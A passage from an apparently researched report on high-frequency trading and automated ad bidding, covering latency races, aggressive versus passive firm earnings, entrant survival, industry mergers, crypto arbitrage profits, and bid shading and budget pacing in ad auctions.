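The size of the cost is much less certain than the existence of the races. The estimated saving ranges from 7% with the 50-microsecond window to 42% with the 3-millisecond one. The researchers' global figure, about $5 billion a year for shares alone, is even less certain. They applied the London rate to trading volumes elsewhere, adjusted for how much prices moved, and got a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion for 2018. This method ignores differences between countries in how trading works. In the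 US, for example, many exchanges trade the same shares, which creates more opportunities for one exchange's quotes to fall behind another's. Budish was also arguing for batch auctions before the study, though the range of results lets readers see how much the estimate depends on the choice of window.

### Newer measurements

The London data are eleven years old but are still the usual source for the size of the race. Aldridge's survey from September 2026 and *Engineered Simultaneity* (2026), a paper about the delays between US exchanges, both rely on them. *Engineered Simultaneity* notes that the London races took place at a single exchange, where order of arrival determined the result. In the US, some traders also see prices earlier than others. In a sample from 2015 and 2016, firms that bought data directly from the exchanges saw a new quote within tens of microseconds, while users of the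 official combined feed waited about 1,128 microseconds. The combined feed has since become faster.

*Engineered Simultaneity* also cites a study of dark pools, private venues that hide their orders and often copy their prices from a public exchange. When the copied price was out of date, high-frequency traders were on the profitable side of 96% to 99% of the trades. This shows a large advantage for speed, but not whether a fast firm would have earned less by posting quotes instead.

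Other work from 2026 uses public data, which leave out those who lose the races. *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation* (2026) reports that events in the order book often come about 29 microseconds apart. That is roughly the time between a trader sending an order and its effect appearing on the public feed, so many programs must be reacting almost as soon as they see a change. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* used more than a year of data on Nasdaq-100 futures and found that the exchange often processed consecutive transactions within a fraction of a microsecond. The activity after trades resembled a race, but the study did not determine why the orders arrived so close together.

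*Data-Driven Measures of High-Frequency Trading* (2026) counts sniping opportunities rather than races. It records one whenever the midpoint jumps to more than a cent above the previous best offer to sell, or more than a cent below the previous best offer to buy. Its tests are based on the idea that frequent opportunities should attract fast aggressive trading and discourage fast market makers from quoting. Counting opportunities is useful for studying markets whose message records are secret, but it can't show how many firms pursued each one.

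Cryptocurrency trading provides the clearest recent sign that the race is accelerating. *A Truckload of Satoshis* (2026) measured the time between the two steps of a simple arbitrage trade on the exchanges Binance and Kraken. On Binance, when a passive order was followed by an aggressive one, the gap was originally 70 to 80 milliseconds for most of the volume. By the last months of the data, it was under 10 milliseconds for nearly all of it. Profit per trade fell over the same period, which suggests that competition had increased. The figures cover volume, not individual traders, so slow traders may have left or they may have bought faster systems.

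## What aggressive and passive trading firms earned

The London records show who won each race but not what a firm earned over a whole day, so they can't show whether taking liquidity earns more than posting it. The most detailed earnings figures come from the E-mini, where aggressive firms earned several times as much as passive ones on average. Aggressive firms' share of trading also grew over two years, but most of that share came from firms that mixed the two styles. The earnings gap narrows or reverses on some measures.

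### Returns and revenue in the E-mini

Baron and colleagues used records from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US futures regulator, that identify both sides of every trade from August 2010 to August 2012. They left out the four months a year in which the main contract expires. The E-mini is a good market for comparing the two styles because it trades on a single exchange, which had no official market makers and paid no rebates for posting orders. It is also zero-sum, meaning that one trader's gains are other traders' losses.

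To compare firms of different sizes, the researchers divided each firm's revenue by the full value of its largest position that month. They then calculated each firm's alpha, the return left after subtracting what the firm would have earned from its exposure to the stock market and three other common sources of return. The table also gives each group's Sharpe ratio, which is the average return divided by how much the return varies from day to day, scaled to a year.

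| | Aggressive | Mixed | Passive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | 18 | 39 | 28 |
| Mean annual alpha | 90.67% | 28.18% | 23.22% |
| Median annual alpha | 37.06% | 23.15% | 14.88% |
| Mean daily revenue per firm | $74,000 | $27,910 | $12,600 |
| Mean revenue per contract | $0.65 | $0.40 | $0.66 |
| Median revenue per contract | $0.65 | $0.46 | $0.41 |
| Mean Sharpe ratio | 4.29 | 5.26 | 5.85 |
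| Median Sharpe ratio | 3.86 | 4.38 | 4.52 |

The average aggressive firm had almost four times the alpha of the average passive firm and almost six times the revenue, about $18.6 million a year in this one contract compared with $3.2 million. Baron and colleagues concluded that HFT firms have a strong incentive to take liquidity. The true returns were probably several times higher for every group, because traders had to deposit only about a tenth of a contract's value.

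The groups rank in the opposite order on Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to risk. Passive firms earned less but more steadily, and had the highest mean and median ratios. That would have given an investor comparing firms on this measure a slight reason to prefer a passive one. All three groups had far higher ratios than the S&P 500, for which Baron and colleagues quote 0.31.

The gap is also smaller per contract. Mean earnings per contract were practically the same for aggressive and passive firms, at about a twentieth of the contract's $12.50 minimum price step, but the median was higher for aggressive firms. The aggressive group as a whole also earned more, making 85 cents per contract against 46 cents for the passive group. Part of the aggressive firms' lead in daily revenue therefore came from volume. In August 2010, the average aggressive firm traded about two and a half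 times as many contracts as the average passive firm.

### Where the money came from

The E-mini figures seem to contradict the sniping model in the previous section, which implies that equally fast firms earn the same from sniping as from quoting. But the aggressive firms may not have earned their money mainly from sniping. Baron and colleagues split each firm's August 2010 revenue by the length, in trades, of the price swings that produced it. A firm gains at a given length if it tends to hold contracts while the price rises over that many trades.

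The median aggressive firm lost about $5,300 a day on swings lasting 101 to 1,000 trades. It made about $22,000 a day on swings of 1,001 to 10,000 trades and another $22,000 or so on swings of 10,001 to 100,000. At the E-mini's pace of roughly ten trades a second, 1,000 trades take under two minutes and 100,000 take almost three hours. The median passive firm gained on swings of up to 1,000 trades and lost on longer ones. So the aggressive firms seem to have earned their revenue more by predicting prices over minutes or hours than by winning races that last microseconds. Speed could still have helped, because if a firm sniped a quote and held the contract for an hour, its gain would appear in the longer swings.

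To find whose losses paid for these gains, Baron and colleagues valued every trade in August 2010 at the market price one minute later and added up the results for each pair of groups. The table gives the totals in millions of dollars, with a minus sign where the group in the first column lost money.

| Gains to | From aggressive firms | From mixed firms | From passive firms | From all other traders | Total |
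|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive firms | – | 7.19 | 2.56 | 12.21 | 21.95 |
| Mixed firms | −7.19 | – | 1.40 | 18.56 | 12.77 |
| Passive firms | −2.56 | −1.40 | – | 4.46 | 0.50 |

About 44% of the aggressive firms' gains came from other HFT firms, and three quarters of that came from mixed firms. Passive firms gained $4.46 million from ordinary traders and slower market makers but lost almost nine tenths of it to the other two HFT groups, leaving them with a small net gain.

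These one-minute gains are not revenue. The three groups' totals add up to about $35 million, but *The Trading Profits of High Frequency Traders* (Baron, Brogaard and Kirilenko, 2012), an earlier draft of the study, reports that HFT firms earned about $23.6 million that month when positions are valued at the day's close. Who gained from whom matters more here than the amounts. Aggressive firms took a large part of their gains from mixed and passive firms, so if they drove those firms out, they would lose that income unless someone else posted orders for them to trade against.

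That would mean that taking liquidity earns less as it becomes more common, and there is weak evidence of this. After adjusting for volatility and for trading by others, Baron and colleagues estimated the aggressive firms' revenue per contract at $1.74 in 2010. It was $0.38 to $0.90 lower in each later half-year, but none of the drops was statistically significant, and daily revenue per firm did not fall. A decline would fit Benos and Sagade's conclusion that trading on news is hard to scale up.

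### How fast the shares moved

The aggressive firms' share of E-mini volume rose by almost half over the two years. The passive firms' share for August 2012 is the HFT total of 55.53% minus the shares of the other two groups.

| Share of volume | August 2010 | August 2012 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive firms | 15.22% | 22.63% | +7.41 |
| Mixed firms | 30.28% | 24.59% | −5.69 |
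| Passive firms | 8.87% | 8.31% | −0.56 |
| All other traders | 45.63% | 44.47% | −1.16 |

With the formula from the section on definitions, the yearly rate of selection for aggressive over passive firms is

*s* = [ln(22.63 / 8.31) − ln(15.22 / 8.87)] ÷ 2 = (1.00 − 0.54) ÷ 2 = 0.23.

At that rate, the ratio of aggressive to passive volume doubles about every three years. From August 2012, passive firms would take about 16 years to fall to 1% of the two groups' combined volume. That is fast compared with most industries but slow compared with how often firms rewrite their programs. The rise is too large to be day-to-day noise, since the August 2012 average was above the highest single day in August 2010 (17.57%).

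However, only about 8% of what the aggressive firms gained came from passive firms. More than three quarters came from mixed firms, which lost the most. Passive firms even gained on mixed firms, at a rate of 0.07 a year. If the market had been selecting for aggressiveness as such, mixed firms should have done better than passive ones, because they took liquidity in 37% of their volume, compared with 12% for passive firms.

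In slides from October 2012, Baron and colleagues reported a similar irregularity in profits for August 2010. Across all HFT firms, those that were more aggressive on average earned more in a typical ten-second interval, after adjusting for volume, volatility and the size of their positions. But among the mixed firms, the more aggressive ones earned less, and among the aggressive firms, being more aggressive still made no measurable difference.

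The aggressive firms gained share mostly by continuing to trade while others cut back or left. The whole market shrank from about 3.2 million contracts a day to 2.3 million. The percentages imply that the aggressive firms' own volume grew by only about 8%, while passive volume fell by about a third and mixed volume by about 40%. Firms that changed type can't explain the rise in the aggressive share, since no firm that began as mixed or passive became aggressive during the two years, according to Baron and colleagues' November 2012 draft.

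Share also did not follow earnings closely, although premise 3 would require it to. In the 2014 draft's group totals, the mixed firms earned the most, about $525,000 a day, compared with $396,000 for the aggressive firms and $107,000 for the passive ones. Yet the mixed firms lost the most share, while the passive firms kept nearly all of theirs. The ranking of the top two groups is doubtful, because multiplying the average revenue per firm by the number of daily observations puts the aggressive firms ahead. But on either calculation, the passive firms had the lowest revenue and did not lose the most share.

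### How reliable the earnings gap is

A few very profitable firms account for much of the difference between the mean alphas. The median aggressive firm's alpha was two and a half times the median passive firm's, while the aggressive firms' mean was four times the passive firms' mean. The 18 aggressive firms' alphas had a standard deviation of about 175 percentage points, so their mean has a standard error of about 41 points. The gap between the aggressive and passive means is 67 points, or about 1.6 standard errors, short of the usual threshold of about two for statistical significance. This test is rough because the distribution is so lopsided.

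A lot also rests on a few months. In August 2011, the aggressive group earned about $2.7 million a day, nearly seven times its average. If the 17 months in the sample count equally, that month supplied about 40% of the group's revenue for the whole period. In January 2012, the group lost about $86,000 a day, while the passive group had its best month and made about $403,000 a day. (The draft also gives the aggressive firms a small positive revenue per contract for January 2012, which doesn't fit with a loss, so they may have roughly broken even.)

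Volatility probably explains part of this pattern. When prices moved more, the aggressive firms' revenue rose and the mixed firms' revenue fell. If the two years had been calmer, the gap might have been much smaller, and the trend in market share possibly different.

The revenue figures don't include costs. The exchange's fee of $0.15 per contract would take about a third of the passive group's revenue per contract and less than a fifth of the aggressive group's, so subtracting it widens the gap in relative terms. Spending on technology could narrow the gap if aggressive firms need to spend more.

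The five firms' filings that Baron and colleagues checked in 2017 give some idea of how much that could matter. Trading profit ranged from 27.4% to 64.5% of trading revenue. If the average aggressive firm in the E-mini kept only the lowest of these percentages and the average passive firm kept the highest, they would earn about $20,000 and $8,000 a day, respectively. The gap would be much smaller, but the aggressive firm would still earn more. This is only a rough guide, since the filings come from large, established firms and don't separate aggressive from passive trading.

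The dollar amounts depend heavily on how the researchers classified firms. For August 2010, the November 2012 draft reports average daily revenue of $45,267 for aggressive firms, $19,466 for mixed firms and $2,461 for passive firms. The October slides used a stricter test for what counts as an HFT firm and called a firm aggressive if it took liquidity in more than 40% of its volume, instead of 60%. With these criteria, the figures were $95,508, $35,562 and $5,484, and the aggressive firms had 25% of the market instead of 15%. Aggressive firms earned the most and passive firms the least in both versions, so the ranking is more believable than any particular amount.

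The comparison of aggressive and passive E-mini firms comes from drafts. The article that Baron and colleagues published in 2019 uses Swedish data and is mainly about relative speed. In the 2017 version, they write that the E-mini and Swedish results agree on the importance of speed, the concentration of the industry and the difficulty of entry for new firms. They don't list the earnings gap between aggressive and passive firms among the shared results.

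In Swedish data from 2010 to 2014, the more aggressive HFT firms earned somewhat higher revenue than others of similar speed. But the fastest firms did better in both aggressive and passive trading. Their aggressive orders better predicted price changes over the next ten seconds, and they kept more of the spread on their passive orders. Some of the apparent reward for aggressiveness in the E-mini could therefore be a reward for speed, especially since the link between speed and revenue there was strongest among the aggressive firms.

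### Other comparisons of posting and taking liquidity

A firm that mainly posts orders can earn excellent returns. Menkveld (2013), in *High Frequency Trading and the New Market Makers*, followed a single high-frequency market maker that began trading Dutch shares in July 2007. Baron and colleagues cite its Sharpe ratio as 9.35, which only about a quarter of the E-mini firms matched. But one successful firm is weak evidence of how the typical market maker did.

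The division into aggressive and passive may also be too simple. *The Competitive Landscape of High-Frequency Trading Firms* (Boehmer, Li and Saar, 2018) identifies three underlying strategies from the trading patterns of Canadian HFT firms, each common to several firms. Two firms with the same share of aggressive volume can follow quite different strategies, and their strategies, rather than their aggressiveness, may determine which of them grows.

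The E-mini data cover only two years, a short time to judge a trend. Estimates for US shares cover a longer period. *Data-Driven Measures of High-Frequency Trading* trains a machine-learning model on Nasdaq records from 2009 that identify HFT firms' trades, then uses public data to estimate how much HFT took and posted liquidity in 8,314 stocks from 2010 to 2023. Between 2010 and 2019, trades in which HFT took liquidity rose from about 27% to 31% of volume, while trades in which it posted liquidity stayed near 19%.

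As in the E-mini, the ratio of taking to posting rose, but only by about 1.5% a year in log terms, roughly a fifteenth of the E-mini rate. At that pace it would take about 45 years to double. The trend then reversed, and in 2020 and 2021 posting rose more sharply than taking. These estimates measure kinds of trading, not kinds of firms, so a single firm can add to both. It is also unclear how well the model tracks slow changes across the whole market, because the test against actual HFT records from Paris for 2010 and 2017 removed movements that all shares had in common.

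The same estimates suggest that volatility doesn't always favor the aggressive side. When Covid-19 hit markets in early 2020, spreads on US shares roughly tripled. At the peak, liquidity taking by HFT was about 5% above its earlier average, and liquidity posting about 13%. The researchers suggest that fast market makers could charge more in those weeks, and that the crisis lasted long enough for firms to move capital into market making.

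They also found that more taking by HFT goes with wider spreads and more posting with narrower ones. A typical difference between shares (one standard deviation) corresponded to spreads 38% wider for taking and 28% narrower for posting. To separate cause from effect, the researchers used differences in share prices. This works only if, after their adjustments, a share's price affects its spread solely through HFT, and they warn against reading the results as firm causal estimates. If the relationship is causal, more aggressive trading raises what firms earn by posting quotes, which would help passive firms stay in the market even as aggressive ones grow.

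## What happened to slower firms and new entrants

Aggressive firms in the E-mini, which mostly took liquidity, had high average earnings, but new ones lost money in their first month and often quit soon afterwards. New passive firms did about as well as established ones. Records from Stockholm suggest that speed explains part of the difference between newcomers and incumbents, although many slower firms kept trading there for years.

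### Entrants in the E-mini

Baron and colleagues compared new firms' daily returns with those of established firms of the same type. They also estimated how much more likely new firms were than established ones to stop trading on any given day. They left out 2010 because they could not tell which firms were new that year. Asterisks mark differences that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

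| | Aggressive | Mixed | Passive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily return of established firms | 0.665% | 0.144% | 0.113% |
| Difference in first month (points) | −0.749* | −0.065* | −0.017 |
| Difference in second month (points) | −0.625* | −0.061 | +0.018 |
| Difference in third month (points) | −0.254* | +0.006 | −0.073* |
| Extra daily chance of exit, first month (points) | 1.86* | 0.46 | 0.17 |
| Extra daily chance of exit, first three months (points) | 1.84* | 0.82 | 0.24 |

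The average new aggressive firm therefore lost about 0.08% a day in its first month. A footnote suggests that the monthly categories may overlap, in which case the loss was nearly 1% a day. New mixed and passive firms made money from the start.

An extra 1.86 points a day adds up quickly. Over a month of 21 trading days, the share of new aggressive firms that survive this extra risk is

(1 − 0.0186)²¹ = 0.67,

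so about a third would be gone, on top of normal departures. At the three-month rate, about 69% would be gone after 63 trading days. These figures are rough because the estimate is based on few exits. Its margin of error allows for a first-month loss of anywhere from 2% to 54%. Some of the exits may also be owners switching accounts.

Even so, competition seems to have driven out new aggressive firms much faster than it changed the market shares of established types. This is probably because an aggressive trader pays the spread on every trade and needs good forecasts to earn it back, whereas a new market maker collects the spread while it learns.

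The average alphas in the previous section cover only firms that were active for at least three months. Anyone choosing which kind of program to launch would also have to count the firms that failed sooner, most of which were probably aggressive.

### Fewer passive firms, but not less passive trading

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the firms' squared shares. Ten equal firms score 0.1 and a monopoly scores 1. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score.

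Among passive firms in the E-mini, the concentration index for profits rose from 0.287 in 2010 to 0.545 in the second half of 2012, equivalent to profits being split equally among 1.8 firms instead of 3.5. The index for trading volume rose from 0.129 to 0.331, equivalent to an equal split among three firms instead of about eight. Nearly all of the rise in volume concentration had happened by the first half of 2011. Among aggressive firms, both indexes barely changed.

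The profit figures call for some caution because Baron and colleagues calculated the index day by day and counted only firms that didn't lose money. A day with few winners therefore looks concentrated, even if different firms win on other days. The volume figures don't have this problem.

Passive firms as a group kept almost all of their share of E-mini trading, but a few firms came to do most of the passive trading. Competition from other passive firms seems to have mattered at least as much to a typical passive firm as competition from aggressive ones.

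### Speed and revenue in Stockholm

In a study published in 2019, Baron and colleagues examined whether speed explains which firms win. They covered 16 HFT firms in 25 large Swedish stocks from January 2010 to December 2014, on every exchange and dark pool where those stocks traded. They ranked the firms each month by how quickly each one made an aggressive trade after its own passive order was filled.

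By this measure, the fastest firm's latency fell from about 62 microseconds in 2010 to about 10 in 2014. Over the same period, the average for the five fastest firms fell from more than 1,280 microseconds to almost the leader's level. The average for all the firms stayed at around 25,000 microseconds.

The table shows the revenue and volume that Baron and colleagues estimated for firms of different ranks, after adjusting for how much stock the firms held, how long they held it and how aggressively they traded.

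| | Outside the top five | Second to fifth | Fastest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily revenue (kronor) | 10,900 | 26,300 | 51,000 |
| Daily trading volume (millions of kronor) | 198 | 399 | 680 |

The fastest firm earned nearly five times as much as a firm outside the top five. Once the researchers took speed rank into account, a firm's latency in microseconds no longer helped to predict its revenue, so a firm that became faster without overtaking a rival would probably not earn more.

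Most of the leader's advantage came from trading more than three times as much as a slower firm. The researchers found no reliable difference in revenue per krona traded, so speed seems to have let firms take more of the available opportunities without making each one more profitable.

The size of the leader's advantage depends on how one measures speed. Ranking firms by how often they were first to post an order at an empty price level doubled the fastest firm's estimated lead over the next four, to about 52,000 kronor a day. The lead was too uncertain to distinguish from zero when firms were ranked by their average reaction time instead of their quickest reactions.

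### Two upgrades and a rainstorm

Fast firms might also have better staff or better forecasts, so these comparisons can't show that speed itself raised revenue. To better isolate the effect of speed, Baron and colleagues used two upgrades to colocation, the service that lets firms keep their servers beside the exchange's. The Stockholm exchange offered faster connections in March 2011 and again in September 2012. Three firms moved up the speed ranking after an upgrade and four moved down.

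| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily revenue of firms that moved up (kronor) | 9,537 | 52,770 | +43,233 |
| Daily revenue of firms that moved down (kronor) | 31,557 | 32,811 | +1,255 |
| Daily volume of firms that moved up (millions) | 416 | 537 | +122 |
| Daily volume of firms that moved down (millions) | 449 | 398 | −51 |

Daily revenue rose by about 42,000 kronor more at the firms that gained rank than at the others. The firms that lost rank traded less but earned slightly more than before, so being overtaken didn't drive them out of the market, at least within two months.

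This is weak evidence, as the researchers acknowledge. Firms chose whether to buy the faster connection, and those that expected to profit from it were the most likely to do so. The paper's standard error for the 42,000-kronor gap, about 6,500, also looks too small, because the standard error for the firms that moved up is about 14,800 on its own. Combining the two groups' standard errors gives about 15,000, which would make the gap 2.8 standard errors, suggestive at best with only seven firms.

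Rain provides a better natural experiment because firms can't control it. The fastest firms send prices between Chicago and the New York area by microwave, which is faster than optical fiber but works badly in heavy rain. In *Every Cloud Has a Silver Lining*, Andriy Shkilko and Konstantin Sokolov studied periods when bad weather disrupted these networks and temporarily removed the fastest traders' advantage. Adverse selection and trading costs both fell, so the speed advantage had evidently been costing other traders money. The study measured market conditions and did not track which firms survived.

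### How slower firms stayed

The number of active HFT firms in Stockholm rose, even though a higher rank brought much more revenue. Dividing the industry's total daily revenue by the average per firm implies that about eight firms were active on a typical day in 2010 and about eleven in late 2014. About half of the firms never came close to the fastest speeds, and when the exchange offered the 2012 upgrade, only about half of the members that could have bought it did so immediately.

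Concentration didn't rise steadily either. The Herfindahl index for volume fell from 0.292 in early 2010 to 0.186 in late 2013, then rose to 0.290 a year later. These values are equivalent to 3.4, 5.4 and 3.4 equal-sized firms.

Baron and colleagues say a slower firm might compete by offering to trade larger amounts, accepting more risk or using its computers to analyze information more thoroughly. Their data don't show which of these the slower Swedish firms did.

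Many of the firms can't have earned much. Those outside the top five earned an estimated average of about $1,400 a day at the exchange rate of late 2014, before paying for staff and equipment. At least a quarter of the 16 firms had negative average revenue over the days they traded. All 16 also traded in other countries, where profits could have covered losses in Sweden, so a firm's presence in these records doesn't prove that its Swedish trading was profitable.

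Newcomers in Stockholm also did worse than established firms. A firm counted as a newcomer whenever it began trading a stock, even if it already traded others. Established firms made about 1,400 kronor per stock per day. Newcomers made 1,900 kronor less than that in their first month and 3,050 less in their second, so on average they lost money. They were also slower, by about 44 milliseconds in the first month and 135 in the second.

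They were more likely to give up, though much less so than new aggressive firms in the E-mini. The paper's text puts the extra chance of exit at 1.4% a day, but the scale of its table implies 0.15%. The lower figure has to be right. The study counts only a firm's last day in each stock, so 16 firms in 25 stocks can make at most 400 exits. If the rates in the table were ten times higher, established firms alone would have made more than 1,200. An extra 0.15% a day removes about 3% of entrants in a month, compared with a third in the E-mini. (Some of the difference may come from mixing all types of HFT firm together.)

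From early 2010 to late 2014, the incumbents' combined daily volume tripled, from 1.6 billion to 4.9 billion kronor, while their revenue per million kronor traded fell from 100 kronor to 44. Their total revenue fluctuated a lot but ended only 16% higher. A firm that kept its 2010 volume and earned the average margin would have lost more than half its revenue. This put strong pressure to grow on passive and aggressive firms alike.

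### What entrants did to incumbents

Newcomers did better on Alpha, a new Canadian exchange. Brogaard and Garriott (2019), in *High-Frequency Trading Competition*, followed 279 stocks there from its opening in November 2008 until September 2012. No HFT firms traded on Alpha for the first five months, and then 11 arrived one after another. They took market share from the firms already there, but they also increased total trading. Spreads narrowed with each arrival, and once four HFT firms were trading a stock, Alpha's spread was close to that of the much larger Toronto Stock Exchange.

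This is hard to reconcile with the sniping model described earlier, where the spread doesn't depend on the number of fast firms. Brogaard and Garriott think the model's assumption that firms compete on price alone is wrong. If each firm instead decides how much to trade, another firm can add to the total and lower what traders pay to trade immediately. They can't rule out price competition, because they don't know the firms' costs.

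Entry probably reduced profits as well. *High-Frequency Trading Competition*, the working paper by Brogaard, Garriott and Pomeranets that preceded the study, found that entrants crowded out incumbents and that revenue data suggested lower profitability. After a passive firm entered, incumbents narrowed their spreads. After an aggressive firm entered, incumbents' trades became less informed, probably because the entrant was trading on some of the same information.

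The Canadian results provide little evidence about failure, because Brogaard and Garriott's main test left out entrants that stopped trading a stock within three months. The entrants had also chosen Alpha for its wide spreads and few rivals. New firms in the E-mini, by contrast, faced the established firms directly because the contract trades on only one exchange.

Competition had a different effect in Sweden, where international HFT firms first entered the stock market in 2009. In *Competition between high-frequency traders, and market quality*, Breckenfelder found that HFT firms took more liquidity when they competed with each other for trades, and that trading conditions got worse. Stocks that attract several HFT firms may also differ from other stocks in other ways. To isolate the effect of competition, Breckenfelder (2024), in *Competition among High-Frequency Traders, and Market Quality*,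 used a tick-size reform that led HFT firms to start trading additional stocks.

*How does competition among high-frequency traders affect market liquidity?* (Breckenfelder, 2020), a summary for the European Central Bank, describes two opposing effects. Competition increases trading, which helps liquidity, but it may also push firms toward speculative trades, which harm it. In Sweden, the second effect was larger. In Canada, the improvement in liquidity came mainly from entrants that posted orders, while aggressive entrants did no measurable harm.

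The first premise of the selection argument is that some programs stay more aggressive than others. The Swedish finding complicates this premise because the firms studied seem to have become more aggressive when they faced rivals.

### Mergers and the industry today

Several of the best-known early firms disappeared through mergers. GETCO, a Chicago pioneer of high-frequency trading, had to publish its accounts when it merged with a larger broker, and Baron and colleagues collected the figures. The dollar costs in the third row are calculated from those in the first two.

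| GETCO | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading revenue ($ millions) | 955 | 865 | 897 | 527 |
| Communication and data costs (% of revenue) | 4.5 | 7.1 | 9.7 | 17.2 |
| Communication and data costs ($ millions) | 43 | 61 | 87 | 91 |
| Trading profit (% of revenue) | 59.6 | 51.4 | 51.5 | 37.5 |

GETCO's spending on communication and data doubled while its revenue almost halved. We would expect this if each firm had to keep spending more on speed to hold its place, but these costs cover more than speed, and trading volumes were also falling in 2012. The researchers saw no clear trend in any firm's fixed costs as a share of revenue, but GETCO's communication and data costs rose every year.

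The broker was Knight Capital, which had nearly collapsed for a different reason. On August 1, 2012, faulty software sent a large number of unintended orders to the market and cost the firm more than $400 million in under an hour. GETCO and Knight merged in July 2013 to form KCG.

Virtu, an electronic market maker, merged with another trading firm, Madison Tyler, in 2011. Its revenue grew from $449 million that year to $758 million in 2015, and it bought KCG in 2017. That left one firm where there had been four, and its main business was making markets. The exit rates in the Stockholm study exclude mergers like these.

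Citadel Securities, Flow Traders, IMC, Optiver and Susquehanna all traded in Stockholm between 2010 and 2014 and are still major independent trading firms. The largest firms have since become much bigger than any in the published accounts, where the highest annual revenue was KCG's $1.27 billion in 2014. In 2024, Citadel Securities had net trading revenue of about $9.7 billion and Jane Street about $20.5 billion. Both also do a lot of slower trading in bonds, options and other products, so these totals don't measure what they earn from speed alone. A dispute over order-sending tactics at the German exchange Eurex shows that firms still compete on speed (see the section on speed bumps).

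In cryptocurrency trading, the accelerating race described earlier has left very little profit per trade. *A Truckload of Satoshis* identified about 402 million likely arbitrage sequences on Binance between 2017 and May 2023. In each, a trader converted one coin into another through a third because the indirect route was cheaper. Total profit after fees was $31.2 million, or about 8 cents per sequence. All the arbitrageurs together earned a little over $5 million a year, less than a third of what the average aggressive firm in the E-mini earned before costs.

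The data can't show how many arbitrageurs gave up, but fees alone could keep newcomers out. The profit estimate assumes that arbitrageurs trade enough to qualify for the exchange's lowest fees, and even then they make only about 0.016% of the value traded. A newcomer who paid 0.02 percentage points more in fees would lose money on the average sequence, even with equally fast software.

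## How bidding programs compete for advertisements

Speed matters much less in ad auctions than on exchanges, because every bid that meets the deadline competes on price alone. Programs differ mainly in how much they bid and for which impressions, so these auctions show the effects of aggressive bidding more directly than the trading records do. In published tests, high bidders often won more impressions but earned less from them, although programs that left much of their budget unspent also did badly.

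### The cost of winning too often

In the first-price example from the opening section, the shoe shop did best by bidding $2 for impressions worth $4. The expected profit, *b* × (4 − *b*)/5, peaks there because its slope, (4 − 2*b*)/5, is zero at *b* = 2. The table shows what four bids would achieve over a million auctions.

| Bid per thousand | Share won | Cost | Profit | Impressions won with a budget of $800 |
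|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 20% | $200 | $600 | 200,000 |
| $2 | 40% | $800 | $800 | 400,000 |
| $3 | 60% | $1,800 | $600 | 267,000 |
| $4 | 80% | $3,200 | $0 | 200,000 |

With a budget of $800, the $4 bid wins only half as many impressions as the $2 bid, because the money runs out after about a quarter of the auctions.

### Estimating the lowest winning bid

A real program has to estimate the distribution of its rivals' bids from past auctions. Some exchanges tell bidders what the lowest winning bid would have been, so a program can learn to predict the ratio of that price to its own unshaded bid, according to *An Efficient Deep Distribution Network for Bid Shading in First-Price Auctions* (2021). Other exchanges report only whether a bid won. *Bid Shading in The Brave New World of First-Price Auctions* (2020) explains that each result then gives a bound on the lowest winning bid. For example,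 a losing bid of $2 means it was above $2, and a winning bid of $3 means it was below $3.

Pan, Kitts and colleagues (2020), in *Bid Shading by Win-Rate Estimation and Surplus Maximization*, used about a billion such results to estimate the chance of winning at every possible bid. Their formula can be written as

chance of winning = *b*ᵏ / (*b*ᵏ + *m*ᵏ),

where *m* is the bid that wins half the time and *k* measures how predictable the price is. The program estimates *m* separately for each impression from the page, device, time of day and other details. It then searches for the bid that maximizes the chance of winning times the profit from winning.

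The best bid usually differs from the most likely winning price. Suppose the value is $4 and *m* is $2. If *k* is 2, the price is hard to predict, and the best bid is $2, which wins half the auctions and earns $1.00 on average. If *k* is 10, the price is more predictable, so a small increase in the bid wins many more auctions. The best bid is then about $2.38, which wins 85% of the auctions and earns $1.38 on average, while a bid of $2 still wins half and earns $1.00.

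Pan and colleagues tested their shading program for about two months at Verizon Media, which bought ads for many advertisers. They compared it with a hypothetical bidder that always paid the lowest price that would win. Bidding full value won the same impressions as the hypothetical bidder, but cost more than four times as much and made no profit. The shading program bid 55% of value on average, and got 60% of the hypothetical bidder's impressions and 47% of its profit.

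Another shading method in the same test bid slightly more, 59% of value on average, and spent more. Yet it won only 56% of the impressions and made 38% of the profit, so it must have bid too high on some impressions and too low on others. The researchers also tried an exchange's shading service, which kept most bids at around 90% of value. It won about 15% more impressions than their own program but made 4.3% less profit. The high bids are unsurprising, since the exchange earns more when prices are high.

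These results come from the company that built the program and rely on its estimates of what each impression was worth. But the main comparison hardly depends on those estimates, since a bidder that bids the full value of an impression can't profit under the first-price rule.

### How an autobidder spends a budget

An autobidder works within a budget, target cost, or minimum return on each dollar that its advertiser sets. It usually bids the value of each impression times a single number, which advertisers often call the pacing multiplier because it controls how quickly the autobidder spends money.

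In a second-price auction for a single ad slot, a program can pick out the best impressions by applying one multiplier to all its valuations. With a multiplier of 0.5, it bids half of what each impression is worth and wins only if the price is below that bid, so every dollar it spends buys at least $2 of value. Raising the multiplier to 0.8 adds impressions that return between $1.25 and $2 per dollar. The best multiplier makes the budget last exactly until the end of the day.

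Nobody knows that multiplier in advance, so the program adjusts it along the way. Aggarwal and colleagues describe a simple method by Santiago Balseiro and Yonatan Gur for the profit-maximizing program mentioned earlier, which bids its value divided by 1 + *a*. After each auction, the program changes *a* by the rule

new *a* = old *a* + step × (payment − budget per auction),

with *a* never falling below zero. (The survey prints the bracket the other way round, which must be a mistake, since the program would then bid more after overspending.)

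Suppose the shoe shop has $100 to spend over 100 auctions, or $1 per auction. Each auction is for a thousand impressions worth $4, and the recommended step size is about 0.1. The program starts with *a* at zero and bids $4. If it wins and pays $3, it has spent $2 more than planned, so *a* rises to 0.2 and the next bid is $3.33. If that bid loses, *a* falls to 0.1 and the program bids $3.64. Over many auctions, these corrections keep average spending close to $1 per auction. Large platforms update less often, typically about every half hour.

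Running out of money early can hurt an advertiser, because every later impression goes to a rival. *AuctionNet* (Su, Huo and colleagues, 2024) includes a sample record of an advertiser with a budget of 7,500 and a target cost of 40 per sale. The money had run out by the 43rd of 48 time steps. The program then missed an impression available for about 8 per expected sale, although it had paid about 31 per expected sale for one that morning.

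### Whether a budget is a stopping point

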